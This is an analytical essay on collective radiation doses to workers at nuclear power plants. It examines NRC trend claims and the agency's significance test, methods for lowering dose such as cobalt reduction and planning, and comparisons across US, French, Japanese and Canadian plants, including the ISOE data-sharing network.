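In its March 2026 report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that the average collective dose per reactor had been below 90 person-rem for 15 years in a row and had fallen overall since 1994. It took this as a sign that plants were carrying out ALARA successfully.

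Both observations are correct, but neither is sensitive to recent changes, and both would remain true for decades if doses never fell again. The average could rise by two-thirds, from 53 to 89 person-rem, without ending the run below 90, and any value below 203 counts as a decrease since 1994.

The agency also gives largely the same explanation as it did for the fall after 1983, citing the end of the Three Mile Island work, efforts to avoid exposure, and the sharing of methods. The end of the Three Mile Island work can explain little of the decline since 1994, because plants had finished most of it by 1987. The other two causes are more plausible, particularly for the years up to 2012, when the average worker's dose was falling. They do not explain why the decline ended, which the report does not address.

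The fall in doses from 1994 to about 2016 supports the NRC's reading, but doses have been flat since then, so the trend is not evidence that ALARA is succeeding now. The plateau does not prove that ALARA has stopped working, because plants may need continual effort just to hold doses at this level as equipment ages, and the rule requires only reductions that are reasonable.

### Why the yearly significance test can miss a slow change

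Each annual report compares the latest average with the previous five years. The NRC calculates

t = (m − x) ÷ (s ÷ √5)

where m is the mean of the five earlier values, s is their standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) and x is the latest value. With five earlier values, the difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if t is above about 2.78 or below −2.78. In the agency's worked example, the average measurable dose has a five-year mean of 0.080 rem and a standard deviation of 0.01, and the latest value is 0.060. This gives a t of 4.47, so the change is significant.

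The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that the 2023 BWR average of 116 person-rem was 12 percent above the five-year mean, a statistically significant increase. It reported that the 2024 average of 95 person-rem was 10 percent below the five-year mean, a significant decrease. The decrease was only just significant, with a t of 2.80.

Neither finding is much evidence about the long-run trend. At Perry, a BWR in Ohio, the collective dose fell from 425 person-rem in 2023, when the plant had 63 outage days, to 37 in 2024, when it had 10. River Bend had no outage days in 2024, and its dose fell by 266 person-rem. Together, the two plants' doses fell by 654 person-rem, almost as much as the net fall of 664 across all 31 BWRs. The dose at the median BWR rose slightly, from 81 to 84 person-rem.

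The test too readily gives a significant result for years like these because it treats the latest value as exact, although that value varies with the outage schedule just as the earlier ones did. Allowing for this variation would divide t by √6, or about 2.4, lowering it from 4.4 to 1.8 for 2023 and from 2.8 to 1.1 for 2024. Neither result would then be significant.

Comparing each year's average with the five-year mean can miss gradual change. The mean represents conditions about three years before the latest value and moves forward every year, so a steady drift creates a gap of only about three years' worth of change, however long it lasts. For all reactors together, the 2024 average would have had to differ from the five-year mean by 4.3 person-rem to count as significant, but a decline of 1 percent a year creates a gap of only about 1.7 person-rem. Over a decade, such a decline would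 lower the average from 56 person-rem to about 51, and a typical year's test would find no significant change. A rise at the same rate would be just as hard to detect.

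## How plants lowered doses

The collective dose from a job is the average dose rate in the work area multiplied by the hours each worker spends there and by the number of workers. If ten people each spend 20 hours where the dose rate is 10 millirem (0.01 rem) an hour, their collective dose is 2 person-rem. Halving any one of the three factors halves the dose. Lowering the dose rate, for example by cleaning a pipe, also reduces the dose from every later job nearby, including unplanned repairs.

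Installing protective measures can also add dose. For example, if shielding halves the dose rate and saves 1 person-rem on a job, but installing it takes 20 person-hours in the unshielded area and adds 0.2 person-rem, the net saving is 0.8 person-rem. If the job takes only 20 person-hours, the same shielding saves just 0.1 person-rem during the work, so the total dose rises from 0.2 to 0.3 person-rem.

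### How radioactive cobalt builds up in pipes

Much of the dose during outages comes from cobalt-60 inside pipes and valves. It starts as ordinary cobalt in hard-wearing parts. Many valves, control rod drives and turbine blades have surfaces of Stellite, an alloy that is 50 to 65 percent cobalt by weight, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2018). Wear and corrosion release small amounts of this cobalt into the water, which carries it to the reactor core. Some settles on the fuel, absorbs neutrons and becomes cobalt-60, which has a half-life of about 5.3 years and emits penetrating gamma radiation. Some of the cobalt-60 later comes loose, travels with the water and lodges in the thin oxide layer that lines the pipes. Anyone working beside such a pipe receives a dose through its wall.

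BWRs have many more Stellite parts in contact with reactor water than PWRs do, and according to the journal, the resulting cobalt-60 is why their outage doses are higher. The NRC's annual reports give another reason, that steam spreads radioactivity to the turbine. In PWRs, the steam generator tubes are a large source of nickel, some of which turns into cobalt-58. Cobalt-58 also emits gamma radiation but decays much faster than cobalt-60.

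### Lowering the dose rate

Replacing Stellite with low-cobalt alloys stops the process at its source. The benefit comes slowly because cobalt-60 already in the pipes takes more than five years to lose half its radioactivity. Filters and ion exchange resins (beads that capture dissolved metals) remove cobalt from the water before it can settle. The filters and resins become radioactive, so plants have to shield and dispose of them.

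Adding zinc to the water reduces the amount of cobalt-60 that sticks. According to the 1999 *Decontamination Handbook* from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, zinc fills gaps in the oxide layer that cobalt-60 would otherwise occupy. Natural zinc offsets some of this benefit because 48 percent of it is zinc-64, which becomes radioactive zinc-65 in the reactor. Plants can avoid this by buying zinc with nearly all the zinc-64 removed.

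Chemical decontamination removes deposits that have already formed. Crews circulate a weak acid solution through the pipes to dissolve the oxide deposits and release the radioactive metals trapped in them. Ion exchange resin then captures the metals, and the plant sends the resin for burial as radioactive waste. Deposits rich in chromium need an extra step with permanganate, because the acid solution alone does not dissolve them.

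The Indian Point 2 PWR in New York used acid to decontaminate its whole reactor coolant system in 1995, with the fuel removed. Radiation levels on the pipes fell by a factor of 7.8. Engineers had expected new deposits to reduce the factor to about 2 within two years, but it was still 6.4. These readings come from instruments held against the pipes and shielded from other sources. Workers' doses probably fell by less, since they also receive radiation from equipment that the acid did not reach.

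Quad Cities, an Illinois plant with two BWRs, combined several of these measures. Nuclear Engineering International reported that around 2005 Quad Cities had the highest doses of any US plant, and that managers feared a total above 1,000 person-rem in one year. In 2004 the plant decontaminated part of its recirculation piping, installed permanent shielding in the drywell (the chamber around the reactor vessel) and replaced low-pressure turbine blades. Dose rates in the unit 2 drywell fell by 75 percent.

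Over the following decade the plant also replaced its Stellite control rod drives and, where it could, its valves, and added zinc and hydrogen to the water. The average dose rate on unit 1's recirculation pipes fell from 88 millirem an hour in 2006 to 19 in the latest outage before the article appeared, the seventh lowest of 34 US units. Because the measures overlapped, their individual effects can't be separated in these figures. By 2014, radioactive decay alone would have removed roughly two-thirds of any cobalt-60 present in 2006, but without the plant's measures new deposits would have replaced much of it.

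Quad Cities is also evidence that careful supervision can lower doses only to a limited extent. The plant's radiation engineering manager, Archie Williams, told the magazine that INPO, the industry's own oversight body, was sending people to study its ALARA program when its doses were the highest in the country. He attributed the high doses to radioactive material already in the plant. If he was right, the program was already controlling time and staffing well, and large further reductions had to come from lowering the dose rate.

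### Reducing hours and workers

Outages are the obvious place to save time, since workers at the ten US sites with the highest doses per reactor in 1994 received over 85 percent of their collective dose during outages, according to the NRC. But a long outage does not always mean a high dose. In 2024, workers at the Canadian reactor Point Lepreau received a collective dose of 122 person-rem during a 253-day outage prolonged by generator problems. At Unit 1 of Bruce A, another Canadian plant, workers received 395 person-rem during a 53-day outage for inspections and maintenance. The Canadian figures come from an international network through which plants share dose data and methods (ISOE 2025).

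Planning reduces the hours that crews spend waiting, looking for tools or redoing work. Quad Cities built spreadsheets that listed each task, the trade that would do it and the hours it needed, and used doses from past jobs as benchmarks. Workers received a dose goal before they entered a radiation area. Managers used to track progress against an assumed daily average, such as 5 person-rem, so a delayed job could make doses look low because nobody had done the work yet. They now set an expected dose for each milestone, so schedule changes no longer affect the comparison.

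Crews can also rehearse a difficult job on a full-size mock-up outside the radiation area, where mistakes add no dose. Cameras and dosimeters that transmit readings let supervisors follow the work from a distance, and robots can inspect or clean the most radioactive equipment. During Point Lepreau's 2024 outage, technicians attached radiation detectors to the machines scanning the reactor's fuel channels. This let them map dose rates across both faces of the reactor without exposing workers, according to NB Power's *2024 Point Lepreau Nuclear Generating Station Environmental Protection Report*. The map will help plan later jobs there.

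Replacing unreliable equipment eliminates entire repair jobs. In 2024, a leaking steam generator tube forced an unplanned shutdown at Kozloduy in Bulgaria. A problem with draining a steam generator for testing added 1.1 person-rem, about 3 percent of that year's dose at the plant's two operating reactors.

There is less evidence for the separate effects of planning, rehearsal and robots than for the effect of chemical cleaning. Engineers can measure the radiation from a pipe before and after decontamination, but they cannot observe how long the same crew would have taken without a rehearsal. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers at Quad Cities together received almost the same dose in all of 2014 as in one week of March 2004. That week was probably during an outage, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, part of which came from cleaner pipes.

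### An outage job that went over its estimate

A job during the 2014 refuelling outage at Fermi 2, a BWR in Michigan, shows how plants estimate and review doses, and how an estimate can be wrong. On the fifth floor of the reactor building, above the reactor, crews moved fuel, repaired the refuelling bridge (the movable platform from which they handle fuel), replaced neutron detectors and tested fuel for leaks.

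Planners first estimated the person-hours and dose rates and wrote a radiation work permit, which sets the conditions for the job. They expected the job to result in a collective dose of 3.7 person-rem. When the crews had received about 80 percent of that dose, the plant held an ALARA review and found that a smaller share of the work was complete. Staff blamed unreliable equipment, poor work quality and human error. The plant did not review the job again during the outage, although workers received about 12 more person-rem.

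| | Planned | Actual | Actual ÷ planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-hours | 9,070 | 20,462 | 2.3 |
| Average dose rate (millirem per hour) | 0.41 | 0.75 | 1.8 |
| Collective dose (person-rem) | 3.7 | 15.3 | 4.1 |

The extra hours alone would have raised the dose to about 8.4 person-rem. The rest of the overrun came from a higher average dose rate. In its review after the outage, the plant attributed the higher radiation levels to a "crud burst", a sudden release of radioactive deposits into the water during shutdown, and to the design and placement of refuelling equipment. It attributed the delays to equipment faults, conflicts over the use of equipment and procedural problems.

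NRC inspectors agreed with these explanations but concluded that better planning could have avoided or reduced many of the problems. They also learned that the plant had promoted skilled workers to supervisor before the outage, which left less experience among those doing the work. They found that managers were rarely present to correct poor practice.

The NRC treats an overrun as more than minor if the job's dose exceeds 5 person-rem and is more than 50 percent above the plan. This job met both conditions, but the inspectors gave it the lowest rating for safety significance and found no violation, because Fermi 2's collective dose had averaged only 65 person-rem a year in 2011–13, far below the 240 per reactor at which the agency considers a higher rating for a BWR. The case led to a documented correction but no penalty. The criterion may also encourage planners to set high estimates, since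 these make an overrun less likely. Inspectors therefore check the assumptions behind estimates, including whether later increases reflect new work or only a failure to control the original work.

### Differences between plants in 2022–2024

Baum and Horan, at Brookhaven National Laboratory's ALARA Center, had already found large dose differences, even between similar plants, in data from around 1980. The table gives recent Nuclear Regulatory Commission figures for selected sites. In its worker totals, a person who worked at more than one plant or in more than one year is counted each time.

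| Site | Person-rem per reactor-year | Exposed workers per reactor-year | Average measurable dose (rem) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **PWRs** | | | |
| Harris | 12.7 | 278 | 0.046 |
| Watts Bar | 56.8 | 791 | 0.072 |
| Average of all PWRs | 31.9 | 414 | 0.077 |
| **BWRs** | | | |
| Peach Bottom | 63.7 | 720 | 0.088 |
| Dresden | 69.7 | 931 | 0.075 |
| Browns Ferry | 81.2 | 813 | 0.100 |
| Quad Cities | 127.9 | 959 | 0.133 |
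| Perry | 168.9 | 704 | 0.240 |
| Fermi 2 | 306.3 | 1,858 | 0.165 |
| Average of all BWRs | 103.9 | 839 | 0.124 |

Watts Bar's dose per reactor was 4.5 times that of Harris, mainly because it exposed almost three times as many people. Harris refuelled in 2024 and had a similar dose in 2022, so its low figure was not the result of avoiding outages.

Dresden and Quad Cities are a closer comparison because they are sister plants of the same design, both in Illinois, and produced almost the same amount of electricity over the three years. They exposed similar numbers of workers, but the average exposed worker at Quad Cities received nearly twice the dose, so either the dose rates were higher there or each person spent longer in radiation areas. Design alone cannot explain the gap. Quad Cities was again in the worst quarter of BWR sites, although its dose per reactor was only about a quarter of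 what its managers had feared two decades earlier.

Doses at Browns Ferry in Alabama were well below the BWR average. When the plant prepared to restart its unit 1 reactor, it set up a cobalt reduction team with members from seven departments, according to Power Magazine. These included procurement, whose staff buy replacement valves and can specify low-cobalt alloys. The team aimed at least to match the radiation levels of the other two units. Its first priority was to remove materials that contain cobalt, and its second was to control radioactivity on surfaces outside the core. The team's work probably contributed to the plant's low doses, but its effect cannot be separated from that of later work using the three-year figures.

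A plant's dose ranking can depend heavily on which years the average covers. Workers at Monticello, a BWR in Minnesota, received a collective dose of 133 person-rem in 2021 and 154 in 2023, but less than 45 in each of 2022 and 2024. The plant's three-year average was 27 percent lower for 2022–24 than for 2021–23 because the later period included only one high-dose year. Ten of the 20 BWR sites changed quartile between those periods. The NRC uses these quartiles to help decide how many hours to spend inspecting each site, so differences in inspection hours partly reflect when sites refuel.

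### Why Fermi 2's dose was so high

Fermi 2's dose per reactor was almost three times the BWR average. It had 2.2 times as many exposed workers as the average BWR, and their average dose was about a third higher. The number of exposed workers therefore accounts for most of the difference, but the annual report does not include the reason so many people worked in radiation areas.

The timing of refuelling outages explains some of the difference. Fermi 2 refuelled in 2020 and in spring 2022, so it probably refuelled again in 2024, which would put two outages in the three-year period. Its average for 2021–23 was about 222 person-rem, lower than the averages for LaSalle in Illinois and Perry in Ohio. But even if nobody had received any dose in 2021, Fermi 2's average for 2021–24 would be 230 person-rem, more than twice the usual level for a BWR.

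Repairs to the torus are a possible cause of the 2022–24 doses. The torus is a large ring-shaped chamber, partly filled with water, that condenses steam in an accident. The plant recoated the chamber's inner surface in 2020, and workers found unexpected damage to the new coating during the spring 2022 outage. NRC's *Fermi Power Plant, Unit 2* (2023) found that the plant had supervised its contractors inadequately, left some industry standards out of the procedures and failed to follow parts of the work instructions. Inspecting and repairing such a large surface takes many people, which would fit the high worker count. The link to the doses is an inference, because the inspectors' findings concern the quality of the coating and not the dose from repairing it.

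One project can account for much of a plant's total dose. At Angra 2 in Brazil, moving 480 spent fuel assemblies to dry storage contributed 28 of the reactor's 58 person-rem in 2024. At Fermi 2, a temporary cause is also more plausible than a permanent design flaw, because the reactor averaged 65 person-rem in 2011–13, about half the BWR average at the time.

### When lower doses also saved money

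In a report for the NRC on decontamination, Munson, Martin and Parkhurst wrote that lower collective doses benefited reactor owners as well as workers, and described decontamination as cost-effective. Lost output is part of the reason. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, so at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, each day of outage costs the owner nearly $1 million in sales. Halving the time a job takes, or eliminating the job, can therefore save money as well as reduce dose.

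Cleaner equipment also makes work easier. Protective clothing and respirators slow crews down, and crews need fewer of them in less contaminated areas. Quad Cities expected shorter outages after it completed its modifications in 2014. Williams said of the plant's ALARA work that there was "not millions of dollars invested". This may be true of the planning and training, but it is unlikely to be true of the new turbine blades and casings. The plant also had a reason other than dose to replace the old casings, because they were corroding.

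Reliable equipment also serves both aims. Nuclear Plant Journal observed that plants with high doses tend to have more equipment problems and unscheduled shutdowns, and may face more regulatory oversight as a result. The shutdowns may add little dose. In Canada in 2024, forced outages accounted for only 1.4 percent of the collective dose at operating reactors, compared with 82 percent for planned outages. Many of the forced outages came from turbine or electrical faults that crews could repair without any recorded dose. If reliable equipment lowers doses substantially, it probably does so by leaving less to repair during planned outages.

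Owners had these commercial reasons regardless of ALARA, so ALARA's own effect should be easiest to see in measures that reduce dose but cost the owner money.

### When dose and profit conflicted

Decontaminating a whole reactor system was highly effective at Indian Point 2, and the benefit lasted longer than expected, but the process requires special equipment, creates radioactive waste and can delay the restart. By 1999 Indian Point 2 was still the only US reactor to have done it and returned to service. Plants were decontaminating individual subsystems about ten times a year, which is cheaper and quicker. EPRI, which had developed some of the decontamination solvents and had an interest in their success, named cost and lost outage time as the main remaining challenges. ALARA would not have required other plants to follow Indian Point 2 if the cost was out of proportion to the dose saved.

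Some measures that protect an owner's investment increase doses. BWRs add hydrogen to their water to stop pipes from cracking, which avoids expensive repairs and the doses that come with them. But hydrogen also causes more nitrogen-16 to leave the reactor with the steam, which raises radiation near the steam lines while the plant is running. Detroit Edison, then the owner of Fermi 2, evaluated the effect of added hydrogen on doses there with help from General Electric, and expected any increase to come from nitrogen-16 in the steam. Because nitrogen-16 has a half-life of about 7 seconds, it disappears soon after shutdown and adds almost nothing to outage doses.

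Increasing a reactor's output can also create work. Quad Cities raised the power of both units in 2002 and then had to install new steam dryers, which remove water droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. This work led managers to fear a total dose of over 1,000 person-rem.

The largest conflict comes from extending a reactor's life. Canadian owners are refurbishing reactors, replacing major components so that the reactors can run for decades longer. Workers at Darlington's unit 4 received 1,098 person-rem during its refurbishment in 2024, compared with an average of 78 at each of Canada's operating reactors. The total for the three units under refurbishment that year was 2,234 person-rem, nearly twice the total for all the operating ones. Better planning and shielding can reduce the dose from such a project, but the decision to extend a reactor's life affects workers' total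 dose much more than most of the measures plants take to lower it.

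## The international sharing system and the records of France and Japan

The world's reactors averaged a collective dose of 49 person-rem each in 2022, almost the same as their 2018–20 average of 48, so the recent plateau in the United States is not unusual. The foreign figures need more interpretation than the American ones. Most of the foreign figures come from the Information System on Occupational Exposure (ISOE), the network through which plants and regulators exchange dose records and methods. ISOE's records are also a natural place to look for evidence that sharing lowers doses.

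### How ISOE works

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body within the OECD, launched ISOE in 1992. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became a co-sponsor a year later, which opened the network to countries outside the NEA, according to NEA's *Information System on Occupational Exposure (ISOE)*. At the end of 2022, the members were 77 licensees, with 351 operating reactors, and 27 regulatory authorities, from 31 countries in all. These figures come from NEA's *Occupational Exposures at Nuclear Power Plants* (2025), the annual report on 2022. The database also holds doses from 18 operating reactors whose owners are not members, and it covers over 91 percent of the world's operating power reactors.

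Each plant reports its annual collective dose, with separate figures for normal operation, planned outages and unplanned outages. It also reports doses for certain jobs and categories of worker. A manager planning a repair can look up the dose from the same job elsewhere and narrow the comparison to reactors of the same design. The database can also divide a plant's outage dose by the person-hours worked. This ratio, called the dose index, helps show whether a high total comes from high dose rates or from long hours.

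Four technical centres run the network day to day. They are in Tokyo, Fontenay-aux-Roses near Paris, the University of Illinois and the IAEA in Vienna. They collect the data, answer members' questions and help arrange benchmarking visits, in which staff from one plant study how another protects its workers. The visits are voluntary for both plants, and ISOE organised only two in 2025.

Symposia reach more people. The one held in Tours, France, in June 2022 had 104 participants from 19 countries. The North American symposium is held every January because plant managers asked for a date that would help them set dose targets for the coming year.

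Much of the exchange is private. ISOE's website has a forum with one group for utilities and another for regulators, so plants can discuss problems among themselves. Reports on benchmarking visits go only to members, and access depends on whether the member is a licensee or a regulator. The website had 848 registered users in 2022, but the forum may not be used much. At its December 2025 meeting, the management board discussed how to revive the forum, according to the summary record from ISOE (2026).

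### Have doses "steadily decreased"?

The latest averages give little support to the claim that occupational exposure at nuclear plants "has steadily decreased around the world since the early 1990s". NEA made this claim at the start of its report on 2022, and ISOE repeated it almost word for word in its country reports for 2024. The table converts ISOE's person-sieverts to person-rem.

| Reactor type | Operating reactors, end of 2022 | 2018–20 | 2019–21 | 2020–22 |
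|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWR | 217 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| VVER (Russian-designed PWR) | 60 | 45 | 41 | 37 |
| BWR | 58 | 77 | 80 | 74 |
| Pressurised heavy-water reactor | 26 | 104 | 114 | 130 |
| Gas-cooled reactor | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| All types | 369 | 48 | 49 | 49 |

*Three-year average collective dose, in person-rem per reactor*

PWRs, which make up well over half of the total, show no decline. Heavy-water reactors, most of them Canadian, had their lowest doses in 1996–98. Their average has since risen, and NEA attributes the recent increases largely to refurbishment. Without heavy-water reactors, the world average fell by about 1 person-rem between the first and last periods, or less than 3 percent.

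VVER doses fell between 2021 and 2022, but more than three-quarters of the net drop came from Ukraine's 15 reactors, whose average went from 53 to 34 person-rem. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, so disrupted operation and maintenance may explain much of the change.

NEA's chart of the period since 1992 shows a downward trend for most reactor types, so the claim is broadly right about the long run, but "steadily" is harder to defend. Paks, a Hungarian plant with four VVERs, has one of the longest published series, which ISOE (2024) included in its country reports for 2023. Its average was 58 person-rem per reactor in 1992–94, 76 in 2001–03 and 65 in 2010–12. It fell substantially only after that, to 26 in 2019–21, before rising to 31 in 2021–23. At Kozloduy in Bulgaria, the combined dose of two reactors fell from 78 person-rem in 2015 to 34 in 2019, and was 34 again in 2024. Some plants are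 still improving. Loviisa in Finland had its lowest collective dose ever in 2023, about 28 person-rem for two reactors.

Germany's average occupational dose fell in 2011 and 2012 because the country closed eight reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The closed reactors were older designs with higher doses than the rest.

### Japan's idle reactors

Japan's reactors distort the averages in a different way. After the 2011 accident, Japan introduced new safety standards, and many reactors have stood idle for years while their owners seek approval to restart. ISOE still counts these reactors as operating because they are not permanently closed. At the end of 2022 it listed 33 operating reactors in Japan, but 23, including all 17 BWRs, were out of service.

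Without refuelling outages, workers at an idle reactor receive very little dose. Japan's own report for 2022 gives these averages:

| Japanese reactors in 2022 | Number | Person-rem per reactor |
|---|---|---|
| PWRs in operation | 10 | 30 |
| PWRs out of operation | 6 | 13 |
| BWRs out of operation | 17 | 5 |

The world's BWR average is much lower with Japan included because Japan has 17 of the 58 reactors. ISOE's published average for 2022 was 65 person-rem, and without Japan it would have been about 90. Other averages change little. Removing all 23 idle reactors raises the average for all types from 49 to 52 person-rem.

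Idle reactors also distort trends. When Japan's BWRs stopped operating, their doses fell and lowered the world average, although no working plant had become safer. Restarting them will have the opposite effect. Two-year or three-year averages do not remove this distortion, because the reactors have been idle for more than a decade.

The operating averages also exclude Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant with by far the highest dose. Workers there received a total of 2,442 person-rem in the year to March 2023, more than workers at all 61 operating PWRs in the United States combined received in 2022. Of the roughly 11,300 people who worked at the plant, 714 received more than 1 rem. Excluding it from an average for operating reactors is reasonable, since it is a damaged site under decommissioning, but ISOE also excludes it from its average for closed reactors.

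Japan's working PWRs are a better guide to ordinary operation. They averaged 30 person-rem in 2022 and 27 in 2023, slightly less than American PWRs. The long shutdown may be part of the reason. After ten years, only about 27 percent of the cobalt-60 in a reactor's pipes remains, so crews returned to less radioactive equipment. If this explains the low doses, they may rise as new deposits form. Kansai Electric, which has restarted seven PWRs, is trying to prevent this by controlling water chemistry and injecting zinc.

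### France's flat record

France has the largest fleet under a single owner. The utility EDF operated 56 PWRs in 2023, and its workers' total dose per reactor was more than twice the American average.

| Year | France (person-rem per reactor) | US PWRs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 61 | 31 |
| 2021 | 73 | 32 |
| 2022 | 69 | 32 |
| 2023 | 72 | 32 |

The French annual average, derived from ISOE's three-year averages, was roughly 67 person-rem in 2018 and 73 in 2019. It has therefore fluctuated around 70 for six years, with a dip in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic.

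EDF reported a lower figure for 2022, 67 person-rem, because it still counted two reactors at Fessenheim that had closed in 2020. EDF's figures rise 7 percent from 2022 to 2023, but about a third of that rise comes from dropping the closed reactors from the count. The Japanese figures have the same problem on a larger scale.

Work to extend reactors' lives is one reason for the high doses. French reactors have a long outage every ten years for inspections, tests and upgrades. The oldest reactors, with a capacity of 900 megawatts each, are now going through their fourth, which prepares them to run beyond 40 years. These outages produce far more dose than ordinary ones. Among the 900-megawatt reactors in 2023, the lowest doses were 269 person-rem for a ten-year outage, 44 for a standard outage and 13 for a short one.

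The second cause is stress corrosion, which EDF found in late 2021 in pipes of the safety injection system. This system supplies emergency cooling water to the reactor. The discovery led to inspections and repairs over the next two years. ISOE's French report calls this the main event affecting doses in 2023. The number of workers who received more than 1 rem over 12 months rose from 102 at the end of 2022 to 153 at the end of 2023, which the report attributes to this work. No worker exceeded 1.6 rem in either year.

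The corrosion's effect on the fleet's average dose is less clear. The first inspections concentrated on the larger reactors, but the average dose there fell from 57 person-rem in 2022 to 50 in 2023. At the 900-megawatt reactors, it rose from 74 (about 78 without Fessenheim) to 88. This pattern fits life-extension work better than corrosion repairs, but their effects are hard to separate because the repairs also disrupted the schedule. EDF postponed three 2022 outages to 2023 and lowered its 2022 target from 80 to 72 person-rem per reactor partway through the year. The corrosion may therefore have reduced doses in the short term by delaying other work.

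Workers spent 2 percent fewer hours in radiation areas in 2023 than in 2022. EDF's figure for dose per hour rose by 11 percent, although the fleet's average dose implies a rise closer to 7 percent. The increase in dose therefore came from work in more radioactive places.

EDF set its 2024 target at 78 person-rem per reactor, above both its target and its result for 2023. The company was still decontaminating circuits and improving shielding to reduce doses, but it planned more outages for 2024. The higher target means that EDF expected the extra work to add more dose than those measures would save.

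The French regulator, then called ASN, observed a clear deterioration in radiation protection at EDF's plants in 2019 and 2020, even though 2020 had the lowest average dose of the six years. It observed improvement at several of the plants by 2022. This is a further reason not to use collective dose to judge the quality of radiation protection.

### Which comparisons with the United States are sound

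According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, foreign BWRs averaged 20 person-rem in 2024 and American ones 95, while foreign PWRs averaged 50 person-rem and American ones 32. The detailed data for 2020–22 show that the almost fivefold difference between American and foreign BWRs is misleading.

| Person-rem per reactor | US | All foreign reactors | Foreign reactors without Japan (BWRs) or France (PWRs) |
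|---|---|---|---|
| BWRs, 2022 | 100 | 26 | 60 |
| BWRs, 2020–22 | 100 | 45 | 111 |
| PWRs, 2022 | 32 | 45 | 31 |
| PWRs, 2020–22 | 31 | 43 | 29 |

*Foreign averages calculated from ISOE's national averages, weighted by the number of reactors at the end of 2022*

The BWR comparison is unsound because most of the foreign BWRs were idle. Excluding Japan leaves only ten, in Finland, Mexico, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. They had lower doses than American BWRs in 2022 but higher doses over the three years combined. The average for such a small group depends heavily on individual plants. Laguna Verde in Mexico averaged 630 person-rem for each of its two reactors in 2020, and leaving it out lowers the three-year foreign average from 111 to 70.

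The same correction shrinks the gap in 2024. If Japan's 17 BWRs averaged 7 person-rem, as in 2023, and the other ten were still counted, those ten averaged about 42. That is still less than half the American figure, but one year is too short to judge ten reactors that do not all refuel annually. The best-supported conclusion is that American BWRs have higher doses than those in Finland and Sweden, where they averaged 39 and 51 person-rem in 2020–22. The figures for other countries vary too much to rank.

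The PWR comparison is more reliable, since it covers more than 150 foreign reactors and nearly all of them were running. But the difference comes almost entirely from France. Foreign PWRs outside France averaged about the same as American ones, and excluding Japan's six idle PWRs as well would raise their 2022 average only from 31 to 33. The data therefore support the conclusion that French doses are high, but not that American PWRs outperform foreign ones in general.

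Even sound comparisons of dose are weak evidence about management. NEA warns against using its national averages to judge the quality of radiation protection, because so many factors affect them. Outage frequency is one such factor. In 2022, EDF had 39 outages at 56 reactors, while American owners had 54 refuelling outages at 92, so an average French reactor was more likely to have one.

### Did sharing lower doses?

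NEA credits the global exchange of experience with part of the long decline, along with ALARA regulations, new technology, changes to plant design and better water chemistry. The timing gives the claim about exchange only weak support, because the average dose at American reactors had already fallen by 65 percent between 1983 and 1992, the year ISOE began. ISOE cannot have caused that part of the decline, although plants were already exchanging information through national bodies.

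Better evidence would be dose measurements from before and after one plant copied a method from another. ISOE's recent records contain several exchanges that nearly meet this standard. Wolf Creek, a PWR in Kansas, 3D-printed tungsten shields for drain valves on its steam generators. Each shield cost about $10,500 and reduced doses by roughly 2 person-rem per outage. When the plant presented the results to ISOE's board in December 2025, it reported interest from other American plants, but the record does not include a second plant that installed the shields and measured the effect.

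In another case, radioactive silver caused half the dose rate in some circuits at Tihange in Belgium. Engineers spent several years looking for the source and compared reactor seals with those at Doel, the other Belgian plant, but the results were inconclusive. Tihange stopped searching after EDF's experience confirmed that several plants had the same contamination and simply managed it during operation. This may have saved money and staff time, but it did not lower the dose rate.

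Sharing failures could be just as useful. In 2022, Loviisa tried to reduce its own silver contamination by fitting silver-free seals to a coolant pump system. One seal failed during a test and released several cubic metres of radioactive water and steam. The plant put the old seals back, and the cleanup and extra inspections added about 1 person-rem. Other plants that learn of this can avoid repeating it, although the database doesn't record the doses they avoid.

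ISOE does not closely track which plants adopt which methods. In December 2025, for example, the European centre was still planning a questionnaire to update its information on which plants injected zinc.

Learning can be studied more directly in Canada's refurbishment projects, which repeat similar work on one reactor after another of the same basic type. Both of the main owners belong to ISOE.

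| Reactor | Refurbishment | Collective dose (person-rem) |
|---|---|---|
| Darlington 2 | October 2016 – June 2020 | 2,389 |
| Bruce 6 | January 2020 – September 2023 | 2,309 |
| Darlington 3 | September 2020 – July 2023 | 1,549 |
| Darlington 1 | February 2022 – November 2024 | 1,349 |
| Bruce 3 | from March 2023 | 2,036 by the end of 2024 |
| Darlington 4 | from July 2023 | 1,510 by the end of 2024 |

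The dose at Darlington fell by 35 percent from the first project to the second and by another 13 percent in the third, probably because crews and planners did the job better after having done it before. But the fourth project had already passed the third's total with about two years of work left. Bruce 6, which belongs to a different company, started more than three years after Darlington 2, but its dose was only 3 percent lower. This suggests that experience passes more easily to the next reactor at the same site than to another owner, although the two companies' projects may have differed in scope and in how radioactive the equipment was.

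If good methods spread widely, plants with similar reactors should also become more alike. Russia, where one company runs all the reactors, shows some sign of this. In 2023 its three generations of VVER had nearly equal averages, between 37 and 40 person-rem. Large gaps remain between countries. Russian VVERs averaged 44 person-rem in 2020–22, about three times the average of 15 in both Czechia and Slovakia. Among the 16 countries with a full set of PWR figures, the standard deviation of the national averages grew from 15 person-rem in 2018–20 to 18 in 2020–22. These recent data show no sign of convergence, but two years is too short to rule out convergence since 1992, and the averages for countries with one or two reactors vary a lot.

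A simple comparison of ISOE members with non-members would be misleading. Germany's last three PWRs were outside ISOE in 2022 and averaged 5 person-rem, less than PWRs in any member country except the United Kingdom, whose single PWR had no outage that year. The German reactors had a newer, low-dose design and were close to permanent closure, so their low doses can't be used to judge the value of membership.

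The evidence that international sharing lowered doses is only an association. Doses fell while ISOE was growing, and plants did exchange methods that work, but ISOE's reports do not separate the effect of sharing from that of other changes. Sharing could still have helped a good deal. Plants that learned from each other outside ISOE would also make any difference between members and non-members harder to detect. A stronger test would compare the dose from the same job before and after a benchmarking visit with the dose from that job at similar plants that had no visit. ISOE collects data by job, so this should be possible if the records are complete enough.

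### Late and incomplete data

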